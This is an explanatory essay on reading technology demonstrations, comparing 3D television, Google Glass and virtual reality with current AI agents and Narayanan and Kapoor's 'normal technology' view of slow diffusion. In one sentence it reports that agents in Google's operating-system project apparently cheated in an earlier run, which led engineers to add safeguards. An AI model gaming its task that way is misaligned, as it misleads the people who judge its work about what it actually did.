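# Dazzling consumer technologies that fizzled, and what they teach about reading AI demonstrations

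## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves out

A technology demonstration, or demo, shows a technology under conditions the presenter has chosen. Companies use demonstrations to introduce products, and a striking one can turn a release into a salient launch, one that draws wide public attention whatever its technical or economic importance. Buyers, investors and governments must then judge how much the technology will matter, usually before anyone has used it for long, and they have often judged badly. 3D television, Google Glass (spectacles with a small computer and display) and early virtual-reality headsets all impressed people at launch but found few regular users. Artificial intelligence is now hard to judge for similar reasons, because a well-chosen example can make a system look stronger than it is and a clumsy product can make it look weaker.

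In June 2010 a Best Buy store in Richfield, Minnesota, had about a dozen 3D sets on display. "It's awesome," one shopper said, according to MPR News' *Electronics industry pushes 3D TVs on consumers* (2010). Two years later Nakashima (2012), in *Who's watching?*, reported that fewer than 115,000 American homes had a 3D channel on at any one time, an audience too small for the ratings company Nielsen to measure. The shopper had not misjudged the picture, since the sets really did produce a startling impression of depth. A few minutes in a shop simply gave her no way of knowing how often she would put the glasses on at home, or what there would be to watch. (The store had one proper 3D film in stock.)

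### From one success to an economic effect

Many things have to go right between a demonstration and any change in what an economy produces. Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review scholarship, uses the example of an AI tool for legal research to explain how technologies spread. If the makers of such a tool gave an honest demonstration of it finding the right precedent for a difficult case, they would establish its capability, meaning what it can do at least sometimes, under favourable conditions. Sceptics sometimes undersell this evidence.

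Reliability is how often a system succeeds across repeated tries and ordinary variations of a task, and a demonstration reveals very little about it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, leads a team that evaluates AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes two ways an agent could be 70% accurate. It might always succeed on 70% of tasks and always fail on the rest, in which case a firm can hand over the tasks it succeeds on without checking the results. Or it might fail at random three times in ten on any task, so somebody has to check everything it does. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) distinguished between these two agents. A demonstration would not either, because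 both could produce the same successful video.

The team measured reliability directly, using ten to twelve metrics in four groups. The metrics covered whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, whether it copes with slight changes in its environment, whether it can tell from the record of its own work that it has failed, and whether its failures are recoverable or more like deleting a company's live database. Across models that three leading companies released over roughly 24 months, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team used two benchmarks, so the gap could well differ in size on other kinds of work.

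A demonstration can leave out more than its failures. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, set out what Google's account lacked. The prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and Google did not say how many attempts it took to write. In an earlier run the agents had apparently cheated, after which the engineers added safeguards and started again. Google did not define what would have counted as human help. It reported no check on whether the agents had copied existing code, although student-level operating systems are easy to find online, and it released neither the code nor the logs. Kapoor and Narayanan still counted the episode as further evidence that agents can work for very long stretches,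 with little or no help, on certain kinds of task. It seems to be decent evidence of capability but almost none of reliability, since outsiders saw only one run.

Next, someone has to turn the capability into a product at a price. For the legal tool, that means a licence fee, access to the firm's own files and somebody to call when it breaks. Adoption is people or firms acquiring the technology or starting to use it. It is the easiest thing to count, and companies like to announce it. Sustained use is continued use after the novelty has passed, such as lawyers still opening the tool in month six. It is measured by frequency, retention or hours, and can be much lower than adoption. For example, OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT that work through a problem at length before answering. Nearly a year later, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day, Narayanan and Kapoor noted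 in a September 2025 issue of AI as Normal Technology.

Even heavy use may not raise output much. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. AI speeds up the coding, which he estimates is perhaps a third of the work. If an agent did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, an engineer would get through at most one and a half times as much. He thinks the other two parts are growing, which would lower that limit, but the limit would no longer apply if agents learned to do those parts too. In law, AI has made lawsuits easier to file, which creates more work for lawyers on both sides, so the research tool could save thousands of hours without leaving clients noticeably better off.

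### Narayanan and Kapoor's stages

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also of Princeton, took this division from older research on how innovations spread and brought it into the argument about AI. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates invention, the development of new AI methods such as large language models, from innovation, the development of products that people and businesses can use. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the technology, and diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption rises. Each has its own speed, and the essay's central claim is that the slow ones set the pace, so large economic effects will take decades. The essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

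They have since revised the later stages. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use four stages and pair each with its own kind of measurement.

| Stage | Narayanan's example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without the tool |
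| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

The change matters most in the bottom two rows. The 2025 essay distinguished one person's decision from the wider social process, while the newer version distinguishes them by the kind of change people have to make. Early adoption takes individual learning, which is slow but fairly predictable. Adaptation takes changes to organisations, rules and laws, often by many parties acting together, and Narayanan expects it to take decades. Diffusion in the full sense covers both, since it means a technology's spread through an economy and the changes in work that make it useful.

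Narayanan and Kapoor at first attributed the widespread feeling that AI is arriving at unprecedented speed to a cognitive bias, but by September 2025 they had decided that the feeling was partly justified. People came to the internet gradually in the 1990s, as computers got cheaper and more websites appeared, whereas an AI company can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. They call this deployment and distinguish it from diffusion. Deployment at this speed does make people feel hurried, because everyone who hears of a new use must decide at once whether to bother with it.

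In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks blames many wildly wrong predictions on people jumping from one time scale to another without noticing.

### Two ways to misread a launch

A technology can succeed even if a product built on it fails. In the dot-com bust of 2000–2002, many internet firms went bankrupt and investors lost fortunes, but e-commerce was already becoming part of daily life. Vinsel and Funk, two scholars of technology, use this example in their June 2022 article *Blinded by the Hype* to show that a bubble can leave something valuable behind. A popular product can also have little economic effect. Video streaming had by far the largest market of the newer technologies they compared, at $70 billion, but they thought it highly unlikely to raise productivity and said it often keeps people from their work. They offer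 no measurement to support this judgement, but it is hard to see how streaming would raise output much.

Ignoring this leads people to overrate a technology because its launch dazzles, as television executives did with 3D, or to underrate one because its consumer products disappoint.

Vinsel and Funk were wary of hype, and they came close to underrating AI. They compared its $17 billion market with $446 billion for e-commerce in 2000 (in 2020 dollars) and concluded that people were not buying AI in large numbers. Five months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached about 100 million users in roughly two months. Their figure may have been accurate, but revenue measures what customers have bought so far, and in early 2022 there were hardly any AI products that an ordinary person could use directly.

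Single releases still sway opinion a good deal. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in the "normal technology" thesis surged. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. They expected slow effects even if capabilities kept rising fast, so a dull release should not have won them supporters, and a breakthrough the next day should not have lost them any. This is consistent, but it means that no single release can count against the thesis, so it needs some other test. They concede that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. Their answer is to measure better how many people now use a capability, for how long and for what. They also grant that the whole thesis may be wrong, and think this more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves.

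### Gadgets and general-purpose technologies

Electricity is the usual example of a general-purpose technology. Such technologies spread across many industries, keep improving and lead to further inventions. They depend heavily on complements, the other things a technology needs to be useful, such as content, standards, skills, data or reorganised work.

Gadgets also need complements, but fewer of them. According to *Case study*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 3D television viewers had to wear special glasses costing up to $100 a pair, one brand's glasses did not work with another brand's set, and watching films in 3D also required a new disc player. A few manufacturers and studios could in principle have solved these problems together.

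According to Narayanan, electrifying factories took 40 years. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work, which also meant retraining people and managing them differently. Anyone who looked at factory output halfway through that period could reasonably have called electricity a disappointment.

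A gadget has one main use, so if most buyers leave it unused for a few years, it has almost certainly failed. A general-purpose technology has many uses, most of them unknown at launch, and it keeps improving while people build what it needs, so the success or failure of one early product is weak evidence about the rest.

Narayanan's list of missing complements for AI includes connections to existing systems, the unwritten know-how of professions such as medicine and law, and changes to regulations that currently forbid some useful applications. He argues that no new model will supply these. One objection is that an AI agent might do part of the connecting and learning itself, as electricity could not, in which case 40 years is a poor guide. Narayanan replies that many of the obstacles involve processes that computers can't speed up, such as clinical trials, which often need thousands of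 patients and 10 to 15 years. Much of the disagreement about AI's economic future is about how many obstacles are of this kind.

### AI in late 2026

AI's capability is now the least doubtful part of the story. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the second International AI Safety Report that agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Newer systems have since surpassed that. They also called performance "jagged", because systems that answered expert-level science questions still had trouble with tasks like counting the objects in a picture. In July, Narayanan, who rejects the label of sceptic, said in an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* that AI is going to do any task people can specify precisely enough.

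It is less clear how well AI can do open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between such work and tasks whose results are easy to check, where progress has been rapid. They report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote in their tests. Narayanan described the design in July. The agents get a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers have already worked through but not yet published, so the answer is not online and the judges know the subject thoroughly. These are first results, and the team plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

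Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February. They put use at more than half the population in some countries, but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They judge that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that kind of comparison. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds nothing unusual in how people are taking up generative AI and calls it boring.

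## 3D television: many sets sold, little 3D watched

The 3D sets that impressed the shopper in Richfield had been on the market for about three months. Much of the excitement came from the cinema, where James Cameron's 3D film *Avatar* opened in December 2009 and became the highest-grossing film ever made. Television executives expected people to want the same thing at home. At the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas in January 2010, nearly every large manufacturer showed something in 3D. Sony gave out glasses at the door of its press conference and opened with a 3D Jimi Hendrix. Its chief executive, Howard Stringer, called 3D the most important change in television since colour, according to The Register's *BBC abandons 3D TV, cites 'disappointing' results*. Nine 3D channels launched over the next few years.

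Broadcasters gave up on 3D first. The American satellite company DirecTV cut its round-the-clock 3D channel back to special events in June 2012. The sports network ESPN closed its 3D channel in 2013, and the BBC ended a two-year pilot the same year. Among manufacturers, Vizio dropped 3D in 2013, Samsung in 2016, and LG and Sony in 2017. That left no major manufacturer making 3D sets, a reviewer for the technology site CNET wrote in *Shambling corpse of 3D TV finally falls down dead* (2017).

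### Forecasts and shipments

DisplaySearch, a screen-industry research firm, made a long-range forecast in January 2010 (Digital TV News, *3D Display Revenues Forecast to Reach $22B by 2018*, 2010). Its competitor iSuppli made a higher one in March, assuming that only enthusiasts would buy at first and that lower prices and more programmes would bring in everybody else from 2012 (Digital TV News, *Global 3-D TV Shipments Set to Soar to 78 Million Units*, 2010). In April DisplaySearch raised its short-term forecast because sets were now reaching the shops (Digital TV News, *DisplaySearch Upgrades 3D-Capable TV Shipment Forecast*, 2010).

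Later forecasts were much higher. Advanced Television's *3D TV shipments up 500% in 2011* (2011) reported forecasts from iSuppli, by then part of the research firm IHS. NPD DisplaySearch's *TV to Drive Global Demand for 3D-Ready Devices* (2012) contained its own, and Digital TV News' *Global 3DTV sales to increase 166% by 2017* (2013) reported those of the consultancy Futuresource.

| Forecast | 3D sets a year, worldwide | What happened |
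|---|---|---|
| DisplaySearch, January 2010 | 64 million in 2018 | No major maker still offered them |
| iSuppli, March 2010 | 78 million in 2015 | Sales were dropping sharply |
| DisplaySearch, April 2010 | 27 million in 2013 | Shipments passed this in 2012 |
| IHS iSuppli, May 2011 | 54.2 million in 2012 | 41.45 million |
| DisplaySearch, October 2012 | About 180 million in 2019 | No major maker still offered them |
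| Futuresource, September 2013 | 157.7 million in 2017 | LG and Sony stopped that year |

Manufacturers shipped 2.26 million 3D sets in 2010, 24.14 million in 2011 and 41.45 million in 2012, according to DisplaySearch's counts in Advanced Television's *Global 3D TV sales up 72%* (2013). Shipments beat the April 2010 forecast a year early, and by 2012 they had reached about two-thirds of DisplaySearch's original forecast for 2018. By sales alone, 3D looked like a success in early 2013, and the sceptics looked wrong.

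Some accounts give a lower number for 2012. TechRadar's *4K TVs should have saved 3D*, for example, gives about 25 million sets, or 25.7% of global sales. Those numbers imply a world market of under 100 million televisions, but DisplaySearch's figures imply about 218 million flat-panel sets. The 25 million is almost certainly the 2011 total assigned to the wrong year. Futuresource put 3D at 18% of all televisions sold in 2012, close to DisplaySearch's 19%, so 41 million looks right.

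DisplaySearch's forecast of 180 million is the most instructive. Shipments of 3D displays of every kind had grown from under a million in 2008 to nearly 51 million in 2011, and Jennifer Colegrove, a vice president at the firm, said she expected the trend to continue. In the same announcement she said that people who owned 3D sets "haven't viewed a significant amount of content on them". DisplaySearch treated this as a problem that more programmes and an easier set-up would solve, but it could equally have been a reason to doubt the forecast.

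### Why people bought the sets

People wanted big televisions, which came with 3D. Adding it cost manufacturers little, because the processors that better sets already used for jobs like smoothing motion could also run 3D. Manufacturers packaged it with upgrades that buyers cared about more, such as LED lighting. Nakashima quoted Tom Morrod, an analyst at IHS, who saw "very little direct consumer demand" for 3D and thought buyers associated value with screen size and not much else.

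Sales in the first year, when 3D still carried a large premium, better show what people would pay for 3D itself. The Consumer Electronics Association, the American industry's trade body, had forecast 2.2 million US sales for 2010. Consumers bought 1.1 million, MarketingProfs reported. Paul Gray of DisplaySearch said that manufacturers had forgotten "that a TV is a tool to watch content", according to TV Technology's *3-D TV set shipments to reach 91 million in 2014, DisplaySearch says*. His firm still forecast shipments of 91 million for 2014. Advanced Television's *Shipments of 3D LCD TV panels reach 21m in 2011* (2012) describes how panel makers then pushed 3D through lower prices, which drove much of the later growth in shipments.

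In 2012 the Australian communications regulator asked people why they had bought a new television. High definition was very or extremely important to 78% of them, while 16% called 3D a key reason, according to The Conversation. Anyone in the other 84% whose new set included 3D would still have counted as a 3D adopter. Shipment figures cannot separate these groups, and the same problem arises when software companies add AI features to products people already pay for.

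### How much 3D people watched

Nakashima reports that fewer than 115,000 American homes were tuned to a 3D channel at any one time, while IHS counted 6.9 million 3D-capable sets in the country. Under 2% of the sets were therefore showing a 3D channel at a typical moment. This share understates how many owners watched 3D, because a set used for 3D five hours a week would be showing it only 3% of the time. It also leaves out 3D films on disc and 3D video games.

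The Consumer Electronics Association published a far rosier survey in January 2013. Among owners of 3D sets, 42% said they watched at least five hours of 3D a week and 9% said more than 15, according to ETCentric's *CEA Study Indicates U.S. Adoption of 3D TV on the Rise* (2013). If the owners of the 6.9 million sets in IHS's figure had watched at these rates, at least about 120,000 people would have been watching 3D at an average moment. So the survey and the snapshot could both be roughly true.

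A better reason to distrust the survey is that its count of 3D sets is far higher than sales could explain. It found them in 21% of US homes, which would be more than 20 million homes, but the association's own numbers total roughly 10 million sets, with 1.1 million sold in 2010, about 3.6 million expected for 2011 and 5.6 million sold in 2012. Many respondents were probably wrong about what they owned, and they may have been just as wrong about what they watched.

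Britain's audience-meter readings don't match what the BBC said about 3D viewing. Kim Shillinglaw, the BBC's head of 3D, said that about half of the 1.5 million British homes with 3D sets, or 750,000 homes, had watched the opening ceremony of the London Olympics in 3D, according to Burrell's *3D TV?* (2013). But BARB, the ratings agency, put the ceremony's 3D audience at 113,000 people, out of a total of about 27 million, according to Digital TV Europe's *Olympics fail to win 3D viewers in the UK* (2012). Burrell also reported that fewer than 5% of homes with 3D sets had watched the Queen's Christmas broadcast or *Mr Stink*, a Christmas children's drama, in 3D.

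Pocket-lint reported that the satellite broadcaster Sky had a little over 250,000 subscribers to its 3D channel, which may explain the gap. 113,000 is nearly half of that, so the BBC's "half" may have begun as a share of Sky's customers. Eurosport also showed the ceremony in 3D and supplied no figures, but it is unlikely to have accounted for the other 600,000. The Christmas figure is more plausible. Five per cent of 1.5 million is 75,000, close to the 66,000 people who watched the men's 100 metres final in 3D, according to TV Technology's *Viewers shun 3-D at London Olympics*. These figures suggest that at most around one equipped home in ten watched the ceremony in 3D, though it was free to air and the biggest broadcast of the year.

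### Whether people liked it

Many of the people who did watch 3D enjoyed it. ESPN ran more than 1,000 test sessions at a laboratory in Austin during the 2010 football World Cup and concluded that fans were comfortable with 3D and liked it more than high definition, according to Home Technology Review (2010). ESPN had a stake in that result, but independent research in people's homes found something similar. Jenny Read, a vision scientist at Newcastle University, gave British households new televisions, some with 3D and some without, and asked their members to keep daily online diaries for eight weeks. They reported enjoying television and cinema more in 3D than in 2D, although they enjoyed video games less in 3D and reported slightly more headaches and other ill effects, according to Display Daily's *Recent Report Studies User Experience with Home Use of 3D TV*. Many chose to watch something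 in 3D at least once a week.

*Viewing 3D TV over two months produces no discernible effects* (Read, Godfrey and colleagues, 2016) reports on volunteers who had a free television and answered a daily questionnaire about it. Two months may be too short for the novelty to wear off, but the amount of 3D they watched still varied widely. The study found no sign of harm to eyesight or balance.

A broader sample was much less enthusiastic. In November 2011, Leichtman Research Group telephoned 1,300 Americans who had seen 3D television, and 38% rated it 3 or below on a scale of 10, twice as many as rated it 8 or above. 3D television dazzled some people but failed to impress a larger number, and a sales demonstration or a laboratory study of football fans was more likely to include the people it dazzled.

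### What kept the glasses off

Viewers had to wear special glasses, which were the obvious nuisance and came in two incompatible kinds. Samsung and Sony favoured "active" sets, which flashed the left-eye and right-eye pictures alternately, about 120 times a second. The glasses had a battery and a liquid-crystal shutter over each eye, and the shutters closed in turn so that each eye saw only its own picture. These glasses were expensive, flickered, and in early models ran for only a few hours. They also made the picture look dimmer, because each eye was in the dark half the time. LG preferred "passive" sets, which showed both pictures at once on alternate rows of the screen and used cheap polarised glasses to separate them. These glasses were light and needed no power, but each eye saw only half the rows, or 540 lines on a high-definition set.

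These problems were known before the launch. iSuppli's March 2010 forecast described the cost, comfort and compatibility of the glasses as open questions. TV Technology reported that when the industry surveyed American adults before the launch, more than half said that wearing glasses would not put them off buying. But they were guessing, because they had never tried wearing the glasses regularly to watch television.

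The same people put up with glasses in cinemas, where 3D films brought in 19% of box-office revenue in 2011 (Suciu, 2012). Shillinglaw said this was because people go to the cinema to do one thing, whereas at home they watch differently and find it "hassly" to hunt for glasses first. A family in the living room wants to talk, look at a phone or get up for a drink, and may not own enough pairs for visitors. The cinema hands everyone glasses at the door and turns out the lights, and Sony's press conference in Las Vegas reproduced those conditions rather than the living room's.

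3D programming was also scarce, for economic reasons that selling more sets did little to change. Each 3D camera position needed two cameras on a computerised rig and a person in a back room to adjust the angle between the lenses, which could double the staff. Distributors did not charge specifically for 3D channels, so there was little extra revenue to cover the added cost. Advertisers wanted audience figures, but Nielsen couldn't measure 3D viewing. ESPN ended up rerunning its 3D advertisers' commercials on ordinary channels, using airtime it might have sold to others. AT&T had already dropped ESPN 3D in 2011 because demand did not justify the $10 a month it cost subscribers.

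Meanwhile, sharper screens arrived that required no extra effort from viewers. Worldwide sales of 4K sets, which have four times as many pixels as high-definition sets, were on course to rise from 2 million in 2013 to 14.5 million in 2014, according to Information Display's *Tablet PC and Smartphone Displays Converge*. TechRadar argues that 4K should have saved 3D, because a passive 4K set still gives each eye 1,080 lines. LG built such sets, and one of the CNET reviewer's colleagues used his regularly and thought 3D was finally perfect. LG dropped the feature anyway. Its research showed that 3D was not a top consideration for buyers, and informal reports suggested that owners rarely used it.

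That choice had a precedent. The television pioneer John Logie Baird demonstrated 3D television in 1928. During the Second World War, he told a British government committee that it would come into universal use "within a reasonable period". In its 1945 report, the committee left out 3D and recommended a sharper picture, according to The Conversation.

### The comparison with high definition

In 2012 Bryan Burns, who ran ESPN 3D, responded to the poor figures by saying that high definition had also started slowly and that it had taken five years before anyone knew who was receiving it. A year earlier, Futuresource had forecast that 3D would grow from 4% of US homes to 47% by 2015, which TVBEurope took as support for people who thought high definition was the best guide to 3D's future. The comparison was fair at the time. High definition did become normal, reaching 69% of British television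 households by 2014, as Digital TV News' *Ofcom releases UK communications Infrastructure Report 2014* records. Audiences for 3D were also growing, from 18,000 for the BBC's 3D coverage of Wimbledon in 2011 to 30,000 for the 2012 final.

3D sets spread fast but owners rarely used the 3D feature, so 3D was not slow in the way Burns described. Anyone with a high-definition set and a high-definition channel got the better picture by switching the set on, so more sets meant more viewing. With 3D, the owner had to decide every time to put the glasses on. Nakashima pointed to other differences. Hundreds of American stations had moved to high definition, and the national switch from analogue to digital broadcasting had helped the format spread. About 6% of Americans have eye problems that stop them seeing 3D or make them ill when they try.

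Demand for 3D fell even though studios kept releasing plenty of 3D films on disc, which weakens the objection that broadcasters quit too early for anyone to know what a full schedule would have done. Players that could show these discs dropped from 40% of the US Blu-ray market in 2012 to 11% in 2016. The CNET reviewer had owned a 3D set since 2011 and had used the feature only a couple of times, mainly to demonstrate it to friends and family. When the reviewer offered the family *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* in 2D or 3D over the 2016 holidays, and reminded them about the glasses, everyone chose 2D.

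## Google Glass and virtual reality: failed products and what came after

Google Glass had a far more spectacular launch than 3D television but far fewer buyers. At Google's conference for programmers in San Francisco on 27 June 2012, co-founder Sergey Brin talked by live video with skydivers wearing the glasses in an aircraft overhead. They jumped and landed on the roof of the conference centre, and stunt cyclists and an abseiler helped bring a pair to Brin on stage, according to eWeek's *Google Glass Available to U.S. I/O Attendees* (2012). MPR News' *Life with Google Glass* (2012) quoted the news site Mashable, which called the streaming "nothing short of breathtaking", and then asked whether Glass was a solution in search of a problem.

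The stunt did test the device. Brin (2012) mentioned in *Project Glass demo* that the skydivers had practised, but the video was live and Google scheduled a repeat for the next morning, weather permitting. The camera and the connection evidently worked in rough conditions. But only the wearer could see Glass's most unusual part, a stamp-sized screen at the edge of the frame, so nobody in the hall learned whether it was pleasant to read a message on it, or how many times a day anyone would want to. VentureBeat (2012) reported that a member of the Glass team admitted the team was small and had "only had so much time to try functionality".

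Google had offered a fuller picture that spring, in a video that followed a young New Yorker through the day. Maps and messages dropped smoothly into view, and the battery seemed to last until evening. An Irish columnist wrote at the time that the real device would be "considerably less useful than the clip suggests", and repeated the passage in The Irish Times' *Google Glass and HoloLens powerfully illustrate the danger of overpromising* after Google had withdrawn Glass from sale. The columnist got this right without special access, by comparing the video with what small batteries and screens could do in 2012.

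Programmers at the conference could order a prototype for $1,500. Brin told them "we really want you to shape it", and told reporters that the finished product would cost much less, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google Project Glass*. Google began selling to these "Explorers" in April 2013 and to the public in May 2014, according to History of Information's *Google Introduces "Google Glass" Explorer Edition*. Meanwhile, Bentley University notes, Glass got twelve pages in *Vogue* and appeared on the catwalk at New York Fashion Week. Fashion magazines and shows don't usually feature test equipment, so it isn't surprising that people judged Glass as a finished product.

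### The argument over whether Glass was ready

People inside Google disagreed about this. A former employee told Nick Bilton of the *New York Times* that the team at Google X, the company's laboratory for ambitious projects, knew Glass "wasn't even close to ready for prime time" (Colt, *Google knew Glass 'wasn't even close to ready'*). Bilton reported that Brin also knew Glass needed work but wanted that work to happen in public.

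The laboratory, now called X, gives a more favorable account in its own history, *Google Glass*, which describes public testing as a "living lab" where the team learned from athletes, concert pianists and hairstylists. Both accounts can be true. Bilton's informant had left the company and X has a reputation to protect, but they agree that people paid $1,500 to take part in a test.

A public test can still succeed if outside programmers find uses the inventor missed. In November 2014, Reuters' *Google Glass future clouded as some early believers lose faith* reported that nine of the 16 Glass app makers it contacted had stopped work, mostly because of the lack of customers or the device's limits, and three more had switched to business products. The sample was small, and Google's official site still listed nearly 100 apps, including Facebook's. But Twitter had pulled out, several leading engineers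 had left Google, and owners were selling their pairs on eBay for as little as half price.

Glass had only tens of thousands of users, so developers had little reason to write apps, and the lack of apps gave people little reason to buy it. Tom Frencel, whose company had shelved a Glass game, told Reuters that sales of 200 million would have made a difference. Google also gave no date for a full consumer release. Alex Foster, who was starting a Glass fitness company, lost a venture firm's funding offer when it became clear that no big release was coming soon.

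Google ended consumer sales of Glass in January 2015 and moved the project out of X to a group under Tony Fadell, the founder of Nest, which Google had bought. Google described the 18 months of sales as a successful pilot, while others saw a failure (Levy, 2015, *Google Glass was a product looking for a market*). Glass failed by Brin's own standard, since he had predicted a consumer launch in 2014.

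### What failed on the street and worked in the factory

NCSES, a US statistics agency, gives "no market demand" as the root cause of Google Glass's failure. That nearly restates the failure, but the agency adds that Glass did little that was new for its users and that its developers neglected privacy, security and social awkwardness. Most of these problems depended on where people wore the glasses.

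| | Around town | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Little that a phone didn't already do | Manuals and records in view while both hands are busy |
| Battery | Had to last a day of unpredictable use | Had to last through known tasks |
| Price | The wearer paid $1,500 | The employer paid and could set the price against time saved |
| Privacy | Strangers feared secret filming | Managers could set rules on recording |
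| Looks | Wearers drew stares and jokes | Glass clipped onto safety glasses |

Shevetank Shah, a consultant in Washington, left his Google Glass in a drawer and told Reuters, "I'm a card carrying nerd, but this was one card too many." Other people called wearers "Glassholes". Factory mechanics don't face this stigma, and the screen lets them look something up without putting down their tools and walking to a manual. Doctors could have notes taken without turning away from the patient.

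Google started a workplace programme in April 2014, and the team later rejoined X to build an Enterprise Edition with companies such as Boeing and the delivery firm DHL. The team improved the battery and made the glasses work with barcode scanners. X reports that workers at companies like General Electric (GE) completed tasks 34% faster, citing GE's own investment arm. In 2017, *Harvard Business Review* reported a 34% gain at GE, based on a video of one technician wiring a wind turbine's control box with and without instructions in view. If X's figure comes from the same video, it also rests on a demonstration.

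The workplace edition launched in May 2019, and Google stopped selling it on 15 March 2023, with support ending six months later, according to Google's *Glass Enterprise Edition Announcement FAQ* (2023). The notice gave no reason. The glasses may well have saved mechanics time but brought in too little money for a company of Google's size to keep making them. Sellers' early forecasts were no guide to the product's future. In 2014 CrowdOptic, which supplied Glass software to 19 American hospitals, expected to be in 100 within months.

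### The glasses that came back

In 2023 Meta and EssilorLuxottica, the owner of Ray-Ban, introduced smart glasses that look like ordinary Ray-Bans but contain a camera, microphones, speakers and a voice-operated AI assistant. The research firm Omdia (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped 4.2 million pairs of AI glasses in the first half of 2026. Meta shipped 3.4 million of them, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Google had needed more than a year to get Glass to tens of thousands of people.

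Counterpoint Research, a competitor of Omdia, estimates that 96% of the new glasses have no screen (Tang, 2026, *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*). The screen was the main novelty of Glass. The new glasses do still have the camera, which the skydivers had shown off.

Reports differ more on how fast the market is growing. Both research firms compared the first half of 2026 with the same months of 2025, while EssilorLuxottica (2026) reported on its third quarter, July to September.

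| Source | What it counted | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | AI glasses shipped, first half of 2026 | 127% |
| Counterpoint | AI glasses shipped, first half of 2026 | 263% |
| EssilorLuxottica | Wearables revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 20% |

Omdia's percentage implies about 1.85 million pairs in the first half of 2025. If Counterpoint had also counted 4.2 million pairs in 2026, its 2025 figure would have been under 1.2 million. But Counterpoint uses a broader category, according to EconoTimes' *AI Glasses Put Captions in View as Global Shipments Reach 4.2 Million* (2026), so its totals probably differ in both years. Early sales were so low that a disagreement over a few hundred thousand pairs is enough to double the growth rate. A third firm, IDC, expected 10.6 million AI glasses for all of 2025, whereas Omdia's figures imply about six million at most, if the 4.2 million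 was a record for any half-year.

A less dramatic number comes from the details of Counterpoint's count in Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*. Shipments of glasses without a display rose 258% in a year, but only 22% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Most of the leap had therefore happened by Christmas. (Christmas itself flatters the earlier half, so 22% may understate the trend.)

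The slower revenue growth fits this pattern. EssilorLuxottica's wearables revenue rose to €486 million in the third quarter from €402 million a year before. That category also includes Nuance Audio, its hearing glasses. Sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses slowed from earlier in the year, according to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*. Meta has started offering cheaper glasses under its own name and shops have run promotions, so the number of pairs sold could still be growing much faster than revenue. One quarter isn't enough to tell whether demand is flattening.

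The new glasses look more like ordinary ones, which has made the privacy problem harder. People could spot Glass across a room, but bystanders may not notice that a pair of Ray-Bans has a camera. A small light on Meta's glasses turns on when they are recording, but some users found that they could cover it once recording had begun. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board recommended clearer signals, and Norway's government said it would propose a temporary ban in places such as schools, parks and beaches.

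As with 3D sets, shipments don't measure use. EconoTimes points out that the totals don't show how often buyers use features such as live captions, and some buyers may wear their pair mainly as sunglasses.

### Virtual reality's three waves

Virtual reality replaces the wearer's whole view with a computer-generated scene that shifts as the head turns. Its first commercial wave came in the early 1990s, when the British company Virtuality put machines in arcades, where customers paid for a few minutes in a bulky helmet. Nintendo tried to sell something similar for the home in 1995 with the Virtual Boy, a red-and-black 3D display on a table stand. It sold fewer than a million units, and Nintendo dropped it within a year.

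The second wave began in August 2012, weeks after the Glass launch, when a start-up called Oculus asked for $250,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to make a headset for game developers. It raised about $2.4 million. Facebook bought the company for $2 billion in 2014, before it had sold a finished consumer product.

In January 2016, Goldman Sachs forecast that virtual and augmented reality (which adds images to the wearer's view of the real world) would bring in $80 billion a year in hardware and software by 2025. Its estimates ranged from $23 billion if adoption was slow to $182 billion if it was fast. That summer, IDC predicted that spending on the two would reach $162 billion in 2020. In 2020, IDC estimated that year's spending at about $12 billion.

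Goldman's forecast did little better. IDC expected manufacturers to ship 3.9 million virtual- and mixed-reality headsets in 2025, down 42.8% in a year, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Reality Labs Cuts Add to Fears of 'VR Winter'* (2026). (Mixed-reality headsets also show the real room, through cameras.) At a generous average of $500 each, those headsets would bring in about $2 billion. Adding all 10.6 million AI glasses in IDC's figures, at $300 each, gives about $3 billion more. Software would have had to earn several times as much as the hardware to reach even Goldman's slow case. That was meant to be the pessimistic case, so the analysts had misjudged the range of outcomes as well as the central estimate.

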